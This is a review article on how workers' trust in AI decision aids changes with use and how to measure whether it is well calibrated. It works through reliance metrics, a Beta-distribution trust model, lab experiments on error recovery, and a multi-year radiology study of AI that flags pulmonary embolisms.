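# How trust in AI changes with use at work, and how to measure whether it is well placed

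## What well-calibrated trust is

A decision aid is any automated or AI system that gives a worker advice, an alert, a draft or a proposed action. Radiologists read scans on which software has marked suspicious spots, judges see a risk score before they set bail, pilots share the controls with an autopilot, and programmers accept or delete code that a language model suggests. Workers are usually free to ignore the aid. Whether they do depends in part on how much they trust it, and that trust can rise or fall over months of use, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with how good the aid is.

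Researchers began studying the subject long before today's AI. Much of the early work concerned automation in aviation, at sea and in process control, and the basic terms date from between 1987 and 2004. Newer studies of AI advice have kept most of these terms but have had to define some of them more precisely.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of "uncertainty and vulnerability". The situation matters as much as the attitude, because a worker who could check every output instantly and without effort would not need to trust the AI.

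Reliance is what the worker does, whether that is following the aid's output, using it, or leaving it unchecked. Other writers had defined trust as a willingness to act, or as the act itself. Lee and See object that behaviour also reflects workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the system on, so treating behaviour as trust mixes up several causes. A worker may trust an aid but have no time to use it. People also sometimes have to rely on a system that they do not trust much, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, say that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision.

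If a hospital's usage logs show that its doctors accepted more of an aid's suggestions in June than in January, the doctors are relying on the aid more, but they may not trust it more. They may be busier, or a software change may have made it more tedious to reject a suggestion.

Calibration is the match between a worker's trust and what the aid can do. Lee and See, who take the idea partly from Muir (1987), plot the automation's capability on one axis and the person's trust on the other. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Above the diagonal is overtrust, where trust exceeds capability, and below it is distrust. Jin, Xiao and Hyde (2026), in *Remotely seeing is believing*, summarise Muir as saying that people should calibrate their trust in a system by repeatedly observing how it behaves.

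More trust is therefore not always better. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) complain in *Trust in automated vehicles* that some researchers still aim for the highest possible trust whatever the technology. A rise in trust is good if workers had underrated the aid and bad if they had overrated it, and the trust score alone is not enough to tell which is the case.

In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley call the corresponding faults in behaviour "misuse" (overreliance) and "disuse" (neglect or underuse). Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

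Parasuraman and Riley trace much of the disuse of automation to false alarms, which designers often cause by ignoring how rare the danger is when they set the alarm's threshold. If a fault occurs in one case out of 1,000, an alarm that catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of normal cases will give about ten false alarms for each true one. Workers who stop responding to that alarm aren't necessarily being stubborn, since most of its warnings are false, but they will eventually ignore a true one.

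### The four outcomes of a single case

Misuse and disuse are habits. To measure them, researchers record whether the aid was right in each case and whether the worker followed it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The aid is right | The aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The worker follows the advice** | Correct following: a right decision | Overreliance: a wrong decision |
| **The worker rejects the advice** | Under-reliance: a wrong decision | Correct override: a right decision |

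At this level, overreliance means following the aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. An override is any final decision that differs from the aid's output, whether or not the aid was right. Filling in the table requires ground truth, which is the best available evidence of the right answer that is independent of both the worker and the aid. At work, that evidence often arrives late or not at all.

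Without ground truth, researchers can measure only the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the worker's final decision matches the aid's output. It reveals very little about the quality of the decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine ten yes-or-no decisions in which the aid is right seven times and the worker follows it seven times, an agreement rate of 70%. If the worker follows the seven right recommendations and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten decisions are correct. If the worker instead follows all three wrong recommendations and overrides three of the right ones, the agreement rate is the same but only four decisions are correct.

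The table simplifies real work in at least two ways. When there are more than two possible answers, a worker can reject wrong advice and still choose wrongly, or can partly follow the advice, which a count of "followed" and "rejected" would miss. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose a treatment from a grid of fluid volumes and doses of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Those who received poor advice tended to move to a treatment one square away from what the AI had mentioned, and this partial agreement helped to preserve the quality of their decisions.

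The other problem is that a match between the worker's answer and the aid's does not prove that the aid had any influence, because the worker might have given the same answer anyway. Some experiments therefore record an initial answer before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case as overreliance only if the participant began with the right answer and then switched to the aid's wrong one. This definition is narrower than the one in the table, which also includes cases where the worker was wrong from the start and the aid gave the same wrong answer. Two studies can report different rates of overreliance only because they define it differently.

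### Trust on average and trust case by case

"Well-calibrated" can mean two things. A worker may have the right general level of trust, such as expecting an aid to be right nine times out of ten when it is. Or the worker may be able to tell which individual outputs are good, an ability called discrimination. Lee and See partly covered discrimination when they separated calibration from "resolution", which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, and from "specificity", which is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or only to the system as a whole.

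A worker can have the right general level of trust and no discrimination at all. An example shows how much that costs.

Take 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The aid is right in 90% of them, and the worker alone would be right in 80%. The worker knows the aid's accuracy and reasons that an aid which is right 90% of the time deserves a following 90% of the time. So the worker follows it in a random 90% of cases and uses their own answer in the rest. The expected accuracy is

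0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.89.

Matching the follow rate to the aid's accuracy is a mistake, though it looks like good calibration. If the worker chooses at random when to follow the aid, accuracy rises in a straight line from 80% for a worker who never follows it to 90% for one who always does. Following it 90% of the time therefore gives 89% accuracy, which is worse than following it every time.

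To see where a gain over the aid could come from, it helps to lay out who is right when. If the errors of worker and aid are independent of each other, the 1,000 cases divide like this:

| | Worker alone right | Worker alone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid right** | 720 | 180 |
| **Aid wrong** | 80 | 20 |

In 740 cases the worker and the aid give the same answer, so it makes no difference whose is used. They disagree in the other 260. The aid is right in 180 of those, or 69%, so a worker with no other information should side with it every time. When the worker above uses their own answer in a random 100 cases, about 26 of them are disagreements. The worker corrects the aid in about 8 of these and overrides a right answer with a wrong one in about 18, for a net loss of about ten correct answers out of 1,000.

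Two workers who each override the aid in 60 of the 260 disagreements can end up with different accuracy. The first overrides it in 40 cases where it was wrong and 20 where it was right, so this worker gains 40 correct decisions, loses 20, and ends with 92% right. The second picks little better than chance, gains 20, loses 40, and ends with 88%. Both agree with the aid 94% of the time, and both might correctly say that it is right 90% of the time. They look the same on every measure of general trust, yet the first improves on the aid and the second would do better to accept all its answers. In a yes-or-no task where all errors are equally serious, a worker improves on the aid only if more than half of the overrides are right.

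A worker who always chose correctly between their own answer and the aid's would reach 98% here, since both are wrong in only 20 cases. That ceiling depends on how much their errors overlap. It would be 90% if the worker were also wrong in all 100 cases the aid gets wrong, and 100% if the worker were right in all of them. A worker who is less accurate than the aid overall can still improve the result, provided that the worker makes mistakes in different cases and has some sense of which ones.

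Experiments suggest that this sense is hard to instil. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants worked with a model that was right in 75% of trials. They followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of trials when they saw only an overall recommendation, and in 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input. The study found that the conditions differed in how often people followed the AI but not in how well they told correct advice from flawed advice, so the higher figure is not evidence of better judgement. Even the best group scored below the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

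Schoeffer's *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* makes the general point that when people cannot tell good advice from bad, following more of it still raises their expected accuracy, so a rise in accuracy does not prove that they have become better at telling the two apart. Following more advice can also bring gains and losses that cancel out. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports preliminary results in which people who saw a predicted outcome beside the recommendation seemed to accept more right recommendations and more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy did not change.

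### What overreliance does and does not diagnose

The term "overreliance" can also be misleading in this example. A worker who always follows the 90% aid makes 100 errors, and the four-outcome table classifies all of them as overreliance and none as under-reliance. A manager who looked only at those counts would tell the worker to follow the aid less, which would make the decisions worse unless the worker could tell the aid's correct advice from its incorrect advice.

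Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, find the same contradiction in published experiments. Teams of people and AI score below the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on it too little. Yet the type of error that causes the largest loss is accepting wrong recommendations, which is over-reliance by the usual definition. Guo and colleagues propose to measure reliance only where worker and AI disagree, as the probability that the worker sides with the AI, and to compare this rate with that of an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. Someone above the rational rate over-relies, and someone below it under-relies. Any remaining loss comes from following the AI in the wrong cases, which they count separately as a failure of discrimination.

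Under this definition, the worker who always follows the 90% aid, and has no way to tell one disagreement from another, relies on it exactly as much as they should. This seems the better way to judge a worker's policy. The table's counts are still useful, because a sound policy does not help a patient who receives a wrong diagnosis. But a high count of overreliance describes which errors occurred and does not show that the worker trusts the aid too much.

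Guo and colleagues also score decisions by their payoff rather than by counting errors, which can change what good reliance looks like at work. If a missed tumour does far more harm than an unnecessary second look, a radiologist may be right to look again at many scans that a 90%-accurate aid has cleared. The pair is still compared with the better of what the worker or the aid would achieve alone. In the example, that is 90%, and the pair can exceed it only through discrimination.

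### Why one measurement is not enough

Most of the studies that *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) surveyed as background measured trust with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. A single reading can show, at best, that trust fitted the aid on that day. Afterwards, the worker can gain or lose skill, and the maker can update the aid. The cases can also change, and Walker and colleagues note that trust may be well calibrated for some situations and poorly for others, especially those new to the person. After any of these changes, trust may no longer be well placed, even if the trust score stays the same. Suppose the worker in the example improved from 80% to 95% alone. The belief that the aid is right nine times out of ten would still be accurate, but the worker would now make more errors by always following the aid than by working alone.

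## How trust is expected to change with repeated use

Some researchers expect trust to start high and fall after a worker's first day with an aid, while others expect it to start low and grow. It might also settle near the aid's true reliability wherever it starts, or rise too high when errors are rare. Each prediction could be right for some aids and some workers, so researchers cannot distinguish between them by recording only whether trust rose or fell.

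### The rival predictions

In *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) argue that trust may fall early because of a "perfect automation schema": people who know nothing about a system's record tend to assume that it doesn't make mistakes. Their trust therefore starts too high and drops when they notice the first errors, perhaps below the right level because they expected so much. Good performance can then raise it again, but Lucas and colleagues also think that some losses are permanent and can spread to the developer or to the whole type of technology.

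They contrast this with how people treat each other. We tend to watch a new colleague before trusting them, and trust them more as they prove reliable. Workers who doubt the motives behind an aid may treat it the same way, so their trust would start low and grow. Lucas and colleagues note that workers can be more sceptical of systems from industry because they worry about privacy or the sale of data.

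Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also called *Trust in Automation*, offer a way to reconcile the two. They separate learned trust, which comes from experience, from a person's general tendency to trust and from the effect of circumstances such as workload. Part of learned trust is what the worker already believes on the first day, and the rest changes as the worker sees the aid perform. This division doesn't predict whether trust will rise or fall. Experience should lower trust that began above the aid's ability and raise trust that began below it, so a fall in one office and a rise in another may both be trust moving towards the aid's actual ability. A good test would be whether optimists and sceptics who use the same aid come to agree about it, and whether people who start with equal trust but use aids of different quality come to differ.

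In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human-Robot Teams*, De Visser and colleagues (2020) propose that a person and a robot build up "relationship equity", a store of goodwill that grows or shrinks with each interaction. If they are right, an error should reduce trust less after months of good service than in the first week. They also discuss ways to repair trust when it has fallen too low and dampen it when it is too high.

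Complacency involves attention as well as attitude. Parasuraman and Riley discuss it as a source of misuse, in which operators monitor a reliable system less closely and miss its rare failures. When errors are rare, workers also have few chances to learn from them. If an aid is wrong in 1% of cases and its errors are independent, about 37% of workers will meet no error in their first 100 cases. The less workers check, the more errors they will miss, and the more reliable the aid will seem to them.

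| Prediction | Expected path | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| High start, then a fall | Trust begins above the aid's reliability and drops after the first errors | New users trust the aid no more than it deserves, or early errors leave trust unchanged |
| Low start, then growth | Trust begins below the aid's reliability and rises with good performance | Trust stays low despite a visible record of success |
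| Convergence | Trust approaches the aid's reliability from either side | Users of the same aid remain far apart, or settle together at the wrong level |
| Complacency | Trust stays high or rises while checking declines | After a long run without errors, workers still check as often and catch as many planted errors |

When an aid is very good, convergence and complacency can produce the same rise in trust scores. To tell them apart, a study has to record how often workers check the aid as well as how much they say they trust it.

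### A formal model, worked by hand

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turn the idea of learning from experience into arithmetic. Their model treats trust as a number between 0 (none) and 1 (complete), drawn from a Beta distribution. This is a family of curves on that interval whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The model's prediction is the mean of the distribution:

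predicted trust = α / (α + β).

Each time the aid succeeds, α grows by a fixed amount, wˢ, and each time it fails, β grows by a fixed amount, wᶠ. The model describes each person by the starting values of α and β and the two weights, wˢ and wᶠ.

For example, a worker might start with α = 60 and β = 40, which gives a trust of 0.60. These starting values are invented, but the weights, 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, come from an illustration by Guo and Yang. The aid gets ten cases right, then one wrong, then ten more right.

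| After | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| 1 success | 80 | 40 | 0.67 |
| 10 successes | 260 | 40 | 0.87 |
| The failure | 260 | 90 | 0.74 |
| 1 more success | 280 | 90 | 0.76 |
| 10 more successes | 460 | 90 | 0.84 |

The first success raises trust by almost seven points on a 100-point scale, and the tenth raises it by one. The failure then lowers trust by twelve points, and ten further successes don't quite restore it. It would take 17 successes after the failure for trust to exceed its earlier level.

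Part of the large drop comes from the heavier weight on failures. But with equal weights of 20, the same failure would still lower trust by over five points, more than five times what the success before it added. When trust is already high, people expect success, so a failure gives them more new information than another success does. Finding that errors change trust more than successes do therefore doesn't show that people judge the AI unfairly.

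The weights matter more in the long run. If the aid's reliability r stays constant, trust settles at

r × wˢ / (r × wˢ + (1 − r) × wᶠ).

With equal weights this equals r, so trust converges on the aid's actual reliability. With weights of 20 and 50, trust in a 90%-reliable aid settles at 0.78, and the worker still trusts it too little however long they use it. This assumes that 0.78 on a trust scale means the same as a 78% chance of being right, which no questionnaire guarantees. Trust can therefore become stable without becoming accurate, so a flat line at the end of a study does not prove that trust is well calibrated.

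In this model, the order of successes and failures doesn't affect the final level of trust, because α and β are running totals. Trust after 20 successes and one failure is always 0.84, whenever the failure occurs. But the longer someone has used the aid, the less any single case changes their trust. A failure in the first case would cut trust from 0.60 to 0.40, a loss of a third, whereas a failure after ten successes would cut it by only a seventh.

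This slow adjustment becomes a problem if the aid changes. After 1,000 cases with a 90%-reliable aid, the worker in the example has trust of 0.78. If a software update then cuts reliability to 70%, the worker's predicted trust is still 0.75 after another 100 cases, although the model's long-run level for a 70%-reliable aid is 0.48. Guo and Yang assume constant reliability and say that the model needs further work for systems that improve with time.

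Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task, steering four drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The automatic threat detector was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after every trial. To predict one person's trust, the model learned from the other 38 people and from that person's first ten ratings, and then received a new rating every ten trials. Its root mean square error averaged 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Guo and Yang had simplified both older models to use only the drones' performance, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate they would be with the behavioural data that one of them normally uses.

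Guo and Yang sort participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust changed with performance and then stabilised, "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging, and "disbelievers", who reported very low trust in the drones almost throughout. One of the two measures they used for sorting was how badly the model predicted each person's trust, so "Bayesian decision maker" partly means someone whom the model fits. Still, an average trust curve would hide the four disbelievers among the 39 participants.

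### What happens after an error

In experiments that track trust from case to case, it usually drops after an error and then recovers. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, 68 people read a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error planted in the third answer. Trust fell immediately and then rose along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. Recovery was much the same whether people were given confidence scores, explanations of what the system could do or a chance to give feedback. The Beta model also produces a recovery that is fast at first and then slows, and the 17 answers after the error are probably too few to tell the two curves apart.

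Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) also measured reliance in *The Trust Recovery Journey*. Their 208 participants evaluated each of 14 legal cases before and after receiving algorithmic advice. Self-reported trust fell after both early and late errors and soon recovered, but reliance fell significantly only after early errors. Kahr and colleagues suggest that a good record makes people more tolerant of an occasional mistake, which fits both relationship equity and the Beta model's shrinking steps. However, the reliance result is weak evidence for this unless the drop after early errors was significantly larger than the drop after late ones.

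A driving experiment found no such advantage for late errors. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 drivers in a simulator with automation that let them watch videos but required them to take over when necessary. Each driver completed three drives of about 15 minutes and rated their trust aloud eight times per drive. On the third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, near the beginning for half the drivers and near the end for the rest. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, a difference that chance could easily explain. With only 20 drivers in each group, the reported spreads are consistent with an early drop anywhere from about 19 points smaller to 12 points larger than the late one. Even the early failure came after two complete drives, though Ebinger and colleagues told drivers that each drive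 used a different version of the system.

In the early-failure group, trust had already begun to rise ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it returned to its earlier level during the drive. Drivers also watched the road more during the failures, then went back to their videos about as quickly as they had looked up. Ebinger and colleagues see this as sensible adjustment to what the car could do at each moment. But a car that has left its lane twice in fifteen minutes, for no reason the driver knows, is worse than it seemed at the start. In the Beta model, those failures would stay in the total and hold trust down for a long time. Perhaps the drivers reported only their current trust because they were asked, "How much do you trust the system at the moment?"

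How a study measures trust can also affect whether early or late errors look worse. Ebinger and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, outside driving, that reached opposite conclusions. One gave a questionnaire at the end and found late failures more damaging, perhaps because they were fresh in people's minds. The other added up changes in trust during the session and found early failures more damaging. Ebinger and colleagues suspect that this total included the slow recovery after an early failure but stopped before most of the recovery after a late one.

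A similar problem arises in the worked example. If the worker rates trust after each of the 21 cases, the average rating is 0.70 when the failure comes first and 0.79 when it comes eleventh, but the final rating is 0.84 either way. A researcher would therefore report a clear effect of timing if they averaged the ratings, but no effect if they used only the last one.

In practice, people's trust may depend on when errors happen and how severe they are. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people a classifier in military security and social media moderation settings. It made mistakes at the beginning, at the end, at random points or never, and some mistakes were severe and others minor. Timing and severity affected trust, so accuracy alone did not explain it. Guo and Yang's model does not account for severity, since every failure adds the same amount to β.

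### Whether people notice how good the aid is

Trust can converge on an aid's reliability only if people learn that reliability from experience, and some evidence suggests they can. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), participants estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from either a more or a less accurate model. Those with the more accurate model trusted it more. Their stated trust grew over the 20 cases, and their behaviour showed no decline in trust. Each model's accuracy stayed constant, and the study compared participants who used different models.

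The results are less clear when the aid's reliability changes during the task. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, showed people images of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and asked which colour was more common. Participants gave a first answer, saw the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants rated their trust 31 times. Holland and colleagues excluded people whose first answers were so poor that they had probably not engaged with the task, which left 40 in each group for analysis.

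Trust did not follow changes in the aid's reliability in either group, but dependence did to some extent. Holland and colleagues defined dependence as the share of disagreements in which a person switched to the aid's answer. It rose by about two percentage points per block in the improving group and fell by about three in the declining group, while the aid's reliability changed by ten points per block. The two trends differed significantly, though neither was significant alone. In an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, on which Holland and colleagues modelled theirs, trust fell in both groups, even the one whose aid was improving.

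One possible reason that dependence followed reliability when trust didn't is that people learned about the aid without showing it in their ratings. Another explanation requires no learning about the aid. When the aid is always right, the person is wrong in every disagreement, but when it is right half the time, the person is right in many of them. So if people feel even slightly less sure of their wrong answers, they will switch more often in the reliable blocks. They would then be telling good advice from bad in individual cases, though probably not very well, since final accuracy still rose and fell with the quality of the advice.

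Holland and colleagues wonder whether having people answer before seeing the advice also changed how they viewed the aid. *The Confidence Equation*, published in the Journal of Management Studies, reports that people who received advice after making an estimate stayed anchored to their first figure, slightly more so when the adviser was human. Asking for an initial answer may therefore change the reliance that researchers are trying to measure.

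*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a doctoral thesis from Eindhoven completed in December 2025, finds across its studies that some early experiences with an AI anchored people's behaviour and led to temporary overreliance or under-reliance. In one experiment, people planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks while the AI's performance changed. The thesis also finds that people grew more tolerant of errors as they became familiar with a system, and warns that this tolerance is not always appropriate. Here too, stated trust and actual reliance changed differently.

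The largest of these experiments tested directly whether calibration improves and found no evidence that it did. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) recruited 418 people in Britain without medical training to evaluate an AI that classified skin lesions and showed some of the reasons for its output. Each person saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the AI's performance differed between sets. After each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates. Ventura and colleagues then measured how far these judgements were from the AI's actual performance.

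They concluded that short experience brought no progressive calibration, but the experiment only failed to find evidence of improvement and did not show that none occurred. They tried to model calibration from case to case, could not get reliable estimates and did not report them. Trust ratings fell slightly over the 15 cases, but that trend was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for what participants had read beforehand about the AI. Participants could compare the AI's output with its reliability score and with an outline drawn by an expert, but they never saw the true diagnoses, so they had no direct way to learn when the AI had been wrong.

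Ventura and colleagues also report that the set of cases a person saw mattered far more for calibration than the introductory information did. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated the case-by-case trust ratings were, but only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves. Part of the difference between these figures may come from how calibration is measured. The aid's true accuracy differs between sets, so if everyone gave a rating of 70%, people with one set would look well calibrated and people with another would not. A study that scores trust by its distance from the aid's performance should always check whether trust changed or only the aid's performance did.

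### What these experiments can say about a job

The stakes in a laboratory are small. A participant in the drone study could earn a bonus of up to $5, and the best estimators in the skin-lesion study received £1.50. Ebinger and colleagues tried to raise the stakes on the second of two drives with heavy rain, poor visibility, slight swerves and a threat to half of the driver's pay. Average trust fell from 5.7 out of 7 on the calm first drive to 3.8 on the second. Drivers took manual control 3.3 times, up from 1.3, and spent 27% of the time looking at the video, down from 42%. Danger therefore seems to change reliance a great deal, though the swerves also made the car look worse, and every driver did the calm drive first. The trust people report in a low-stakes experiment is a poor guide to what a surgeon or pilot would report.

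Errors are also much more common in these experiments than they would be with many good aids at work. With an aid that is 99% reliable, about 82% of participants in a 20-case experiment would never see a mistake, so researchers plant errors or use a worse aid. This is reasonable for studying how people react to a failure, but it provides little evidence about complacency, which develops over a long period without failures. The closest these experiments come to such a period is in the study by Holland and colleagues, where the declining group began with 50 correct recommendations in a row. Participants in that group relied on the aid less when it got worse, but 50 colour judgements are a short period in which to become complacent.

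Guo and Yang's model assumes that the person learns at once whether the aid was right, but a doctor may wait months to learn that a diagnosis was wrong, and a manager who rejects a job applicant may never find out. If a worker notices only half of a 90% reliable aid's errors and counts the rest as successes, the aid will look 95% reliable. With equal weights, the model's predicted trust settles at 0.95, which is too high. With the weights of 20 for successes and 50 for errors, it settles at 0.88, close to the truth, because the extra weight on noticed errors nearly offsets the missed ones. The worker's trust would look well calibrated until something made the errors easier or harder to notice.

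Most of these experiments took a single sitting, and the delivery-planning study lasted two weeks. Over several months, workers gain skill, learn where an aid tends to fail and hear about the aid from colleagues. *TIP* (2023) models teams of several people and robots in which trust can spread from one person to another, so someone can form a view of a robot without having used it. Ordinary experiments exclude this influence by isolating each participant. They are also too short to show whether someone still checks an aid's output as carefully in the sixth month as in the first week. Records from radiology departments offer better evidence on that question.

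## What clinical records over months and years show

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. When doctors suspect one, they order a CT scan with contrast dye, and a radiologist looks through hundreds of images for dark gaps in the bright vessels. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a large American health system before and after it introduced AI software that looks for these clots. The records run from 2012 to 2024 and cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at eight sites. Three sites began using the AI in August and September 2019, and the other five began between July 2020 and July 2022.

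When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious area. When it finds nothing, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. In both cases the radiologist makes the diagnosis and signs the report.

### Agreement over five years

For every 1,000 scans with both an AI result and a signed diagnosis, the results divide like this:

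| | Radiologist diagnoses a clot | Radiologist finds none |
|---|---|---|
| **AI flags a clot** | 89 | 17 |
| **AI flags nothing** | 16 | 878 |

The radiologist and the AI agree in about 97% of cases, but most of this agreement could be expected by chance because most patients have no clot. If each had independently flagged about 10.5% of scans at random as showing a clot, they would still have agreed 81% of the time.

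On average, radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative findings but only 84% of its positive ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take this to mean that radiologists accept negative findings more readily. The table suggests a simpler explanation. Radiologists rejected 17 of the 106 positive findings and made a diagnosis despite 16 of the 894 negative ones, so the two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common, but positive findings were much rarer. Any fairly accurate aid that looks for a rare condition could produce this gap, even if its users had no preference for one kind of answer.

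Overall agreement was similar at Northwell Health, another American hospital system. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that AI and radiologists agreed on 97.8% of 32,501 scans there. Agreement on positive scans was 93.75%, ten points higher than at the first hospital system, though the two studies may define a positive scan differently. The Northwell figures combine 18 months of scans, so they don't show whether agreement changed with use.

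In the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and only 12% or 13% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of the scans the AI had marked negative. The same pattern appeared among emergency department patients alone.

The fall in rejections is based on far fewer scans than the total of 117,063. About half of those scans date from before the AI was introduced, and only 53,880 have both an AI result and a diagnosis. The software flagged about 5,700 of these 53,880, and radiologists rejected roughly 940 of the flags over five years.

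### Whether the radiologists changed

The study reports the average rejection rate for the sites and, separately, how rates varied among the radiologists working each year. It doesn't follow the same radiologists from year to year, so a fall in the average doesn't prove that any radiologist began to reject fewer flags.

Many of those radiologists worked only before or only after the AI arrived. The study included 309 radiologists before the AI and 187 after it, out of 389 in all, so 107 worked in both periods and 80 of the 187 were new to the records. After the AI arrived, the average radiologist read these scans in only about 20 different months. If people who tended to reject flags left and people who tended to accept them replaced them, the average would fall even if no one changed their mind.

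The mix of sites also changed. The trend is a simple average in which a site with 2,625 scans seems to count as much as one with 47,175. Time is measured from 2019 for every site, so those that joined later entered the average partway through. If their radiologists began by rejecting many flags, as those at the first three sites did, adding them would have hidden part of the fall. If they rejected few from the start, perhaps because colleagues had told them about the software, adding them would have exaggerated it.

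The developer also changed the software, integrating it more closely with the queue and the image viewer, although Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say its core functions stayed the same. An update that produced fewer false alarms would reduce rejections even if the radiologists did not change. The share of scans that the AI flagged each year would help to test this, but the study reports that share only for the whole period.

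The rate of diagnosis offers a rough check. If the AI flagged a steady 10.7% of scans, a fall in rejections from 30% to 12% should by itself have raised diagnoses from about ten per 100 scans to about twelve. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no discernible change in the monthly rate, but it ranged from 7% to 14%, so a rise of two points could have gone unnoticed. The patients were also changing. The pandemic began within the first year, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% before the AI was introduced to 75% afterwards.

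### Differences between radiologists

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues emphasise that radiologists still differed widely after five years, with some rejecting half of the AI's flags and others almost none. The 95th-percentile rejection rate fell from about 65% in the first year to 30% by the second, then rose to about 50%, while the median fell from around 20% to zero. The researchers suggest that the most sceptical radiologists may have deferred too much for a time and then regained their independence.

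Much of this spread could be luck, because many of the radiologists saw few flags. The less busy half read about 23 scans each with AI results, which means two or three flags each over the whole period. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting a flag, 71% of those who saw two flags would accept both and 29% would reject at least half. The two groups would look like different kinds of radiologist even though they differed only by luck. The busiest quarter saw about 100 flags each, so comparing them with one another would be much more informative.

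Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the comparison is one of many in the study, involves 45 women and 101 men, and gives someone who read a handful of scans the same weight as someone who read a thousand. Neither years since medical school nor the number of scans read was clearly related to agreement.

The software also recorded when a radiologist moved the cursor over the image behind an alert. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call this engagement, and divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they did it:

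| Average share of alerts hovered over | AI's positive findings accepted |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

They suggest that the least engaged radiologists ignored the AI, while the most engaged examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. This is plausible, but hovering over the preview is a poor measure of checking. The typical radiologist had opened the scan before the alert arrived in 99.7% of cases, and could examine it thoroughly without hovering over the preview. The log also records a duration of one minute for every radiologist, so it can't distinguish a glance from a careful look.

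The study averages each radiologist's hovering over the whole period, so it doesn't show whether hovering changed. Hovering is a crude measure of checking, but it would still be useful if researchers tracked it over time. If radiologists hovered less each year while accepting more flags, complacency would be a more likely explanation.

### Learning or growing deference

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations for the fall in rejections. Radiologists may have seen what happened to patients the AI flagged, learned that it was usually right, and adjusted their trust. Or they may have gradually developed automation bias, a tendency to defer to a system and examine its output less critically. The researchers add that hospitals may encourage radiologists to agree with the AI, because missing a clot it had flagged could lead to a lawsuit.

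Each of these would make rejections fall and then level off. To tell them apart, researchers would need an independent diagnosis for the flags that radiologists accepted and rejected, early and late. The only diagnosis in these records comes from the radiologist's signed report, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues extracted it with language-processing software. If a radiologist wrongly accepts a flag, the case is recorded as a clot that both the radiologist and the AI detected.

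Experimental evidence makes the optimistic explanation credible. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. If the radiologists in the embolism study also relied on the AI too little at first, accepting more of its flags could have been an improvement. But Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists wrongly treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, so a radiologist who defers more often won't necessarily combine the two well.

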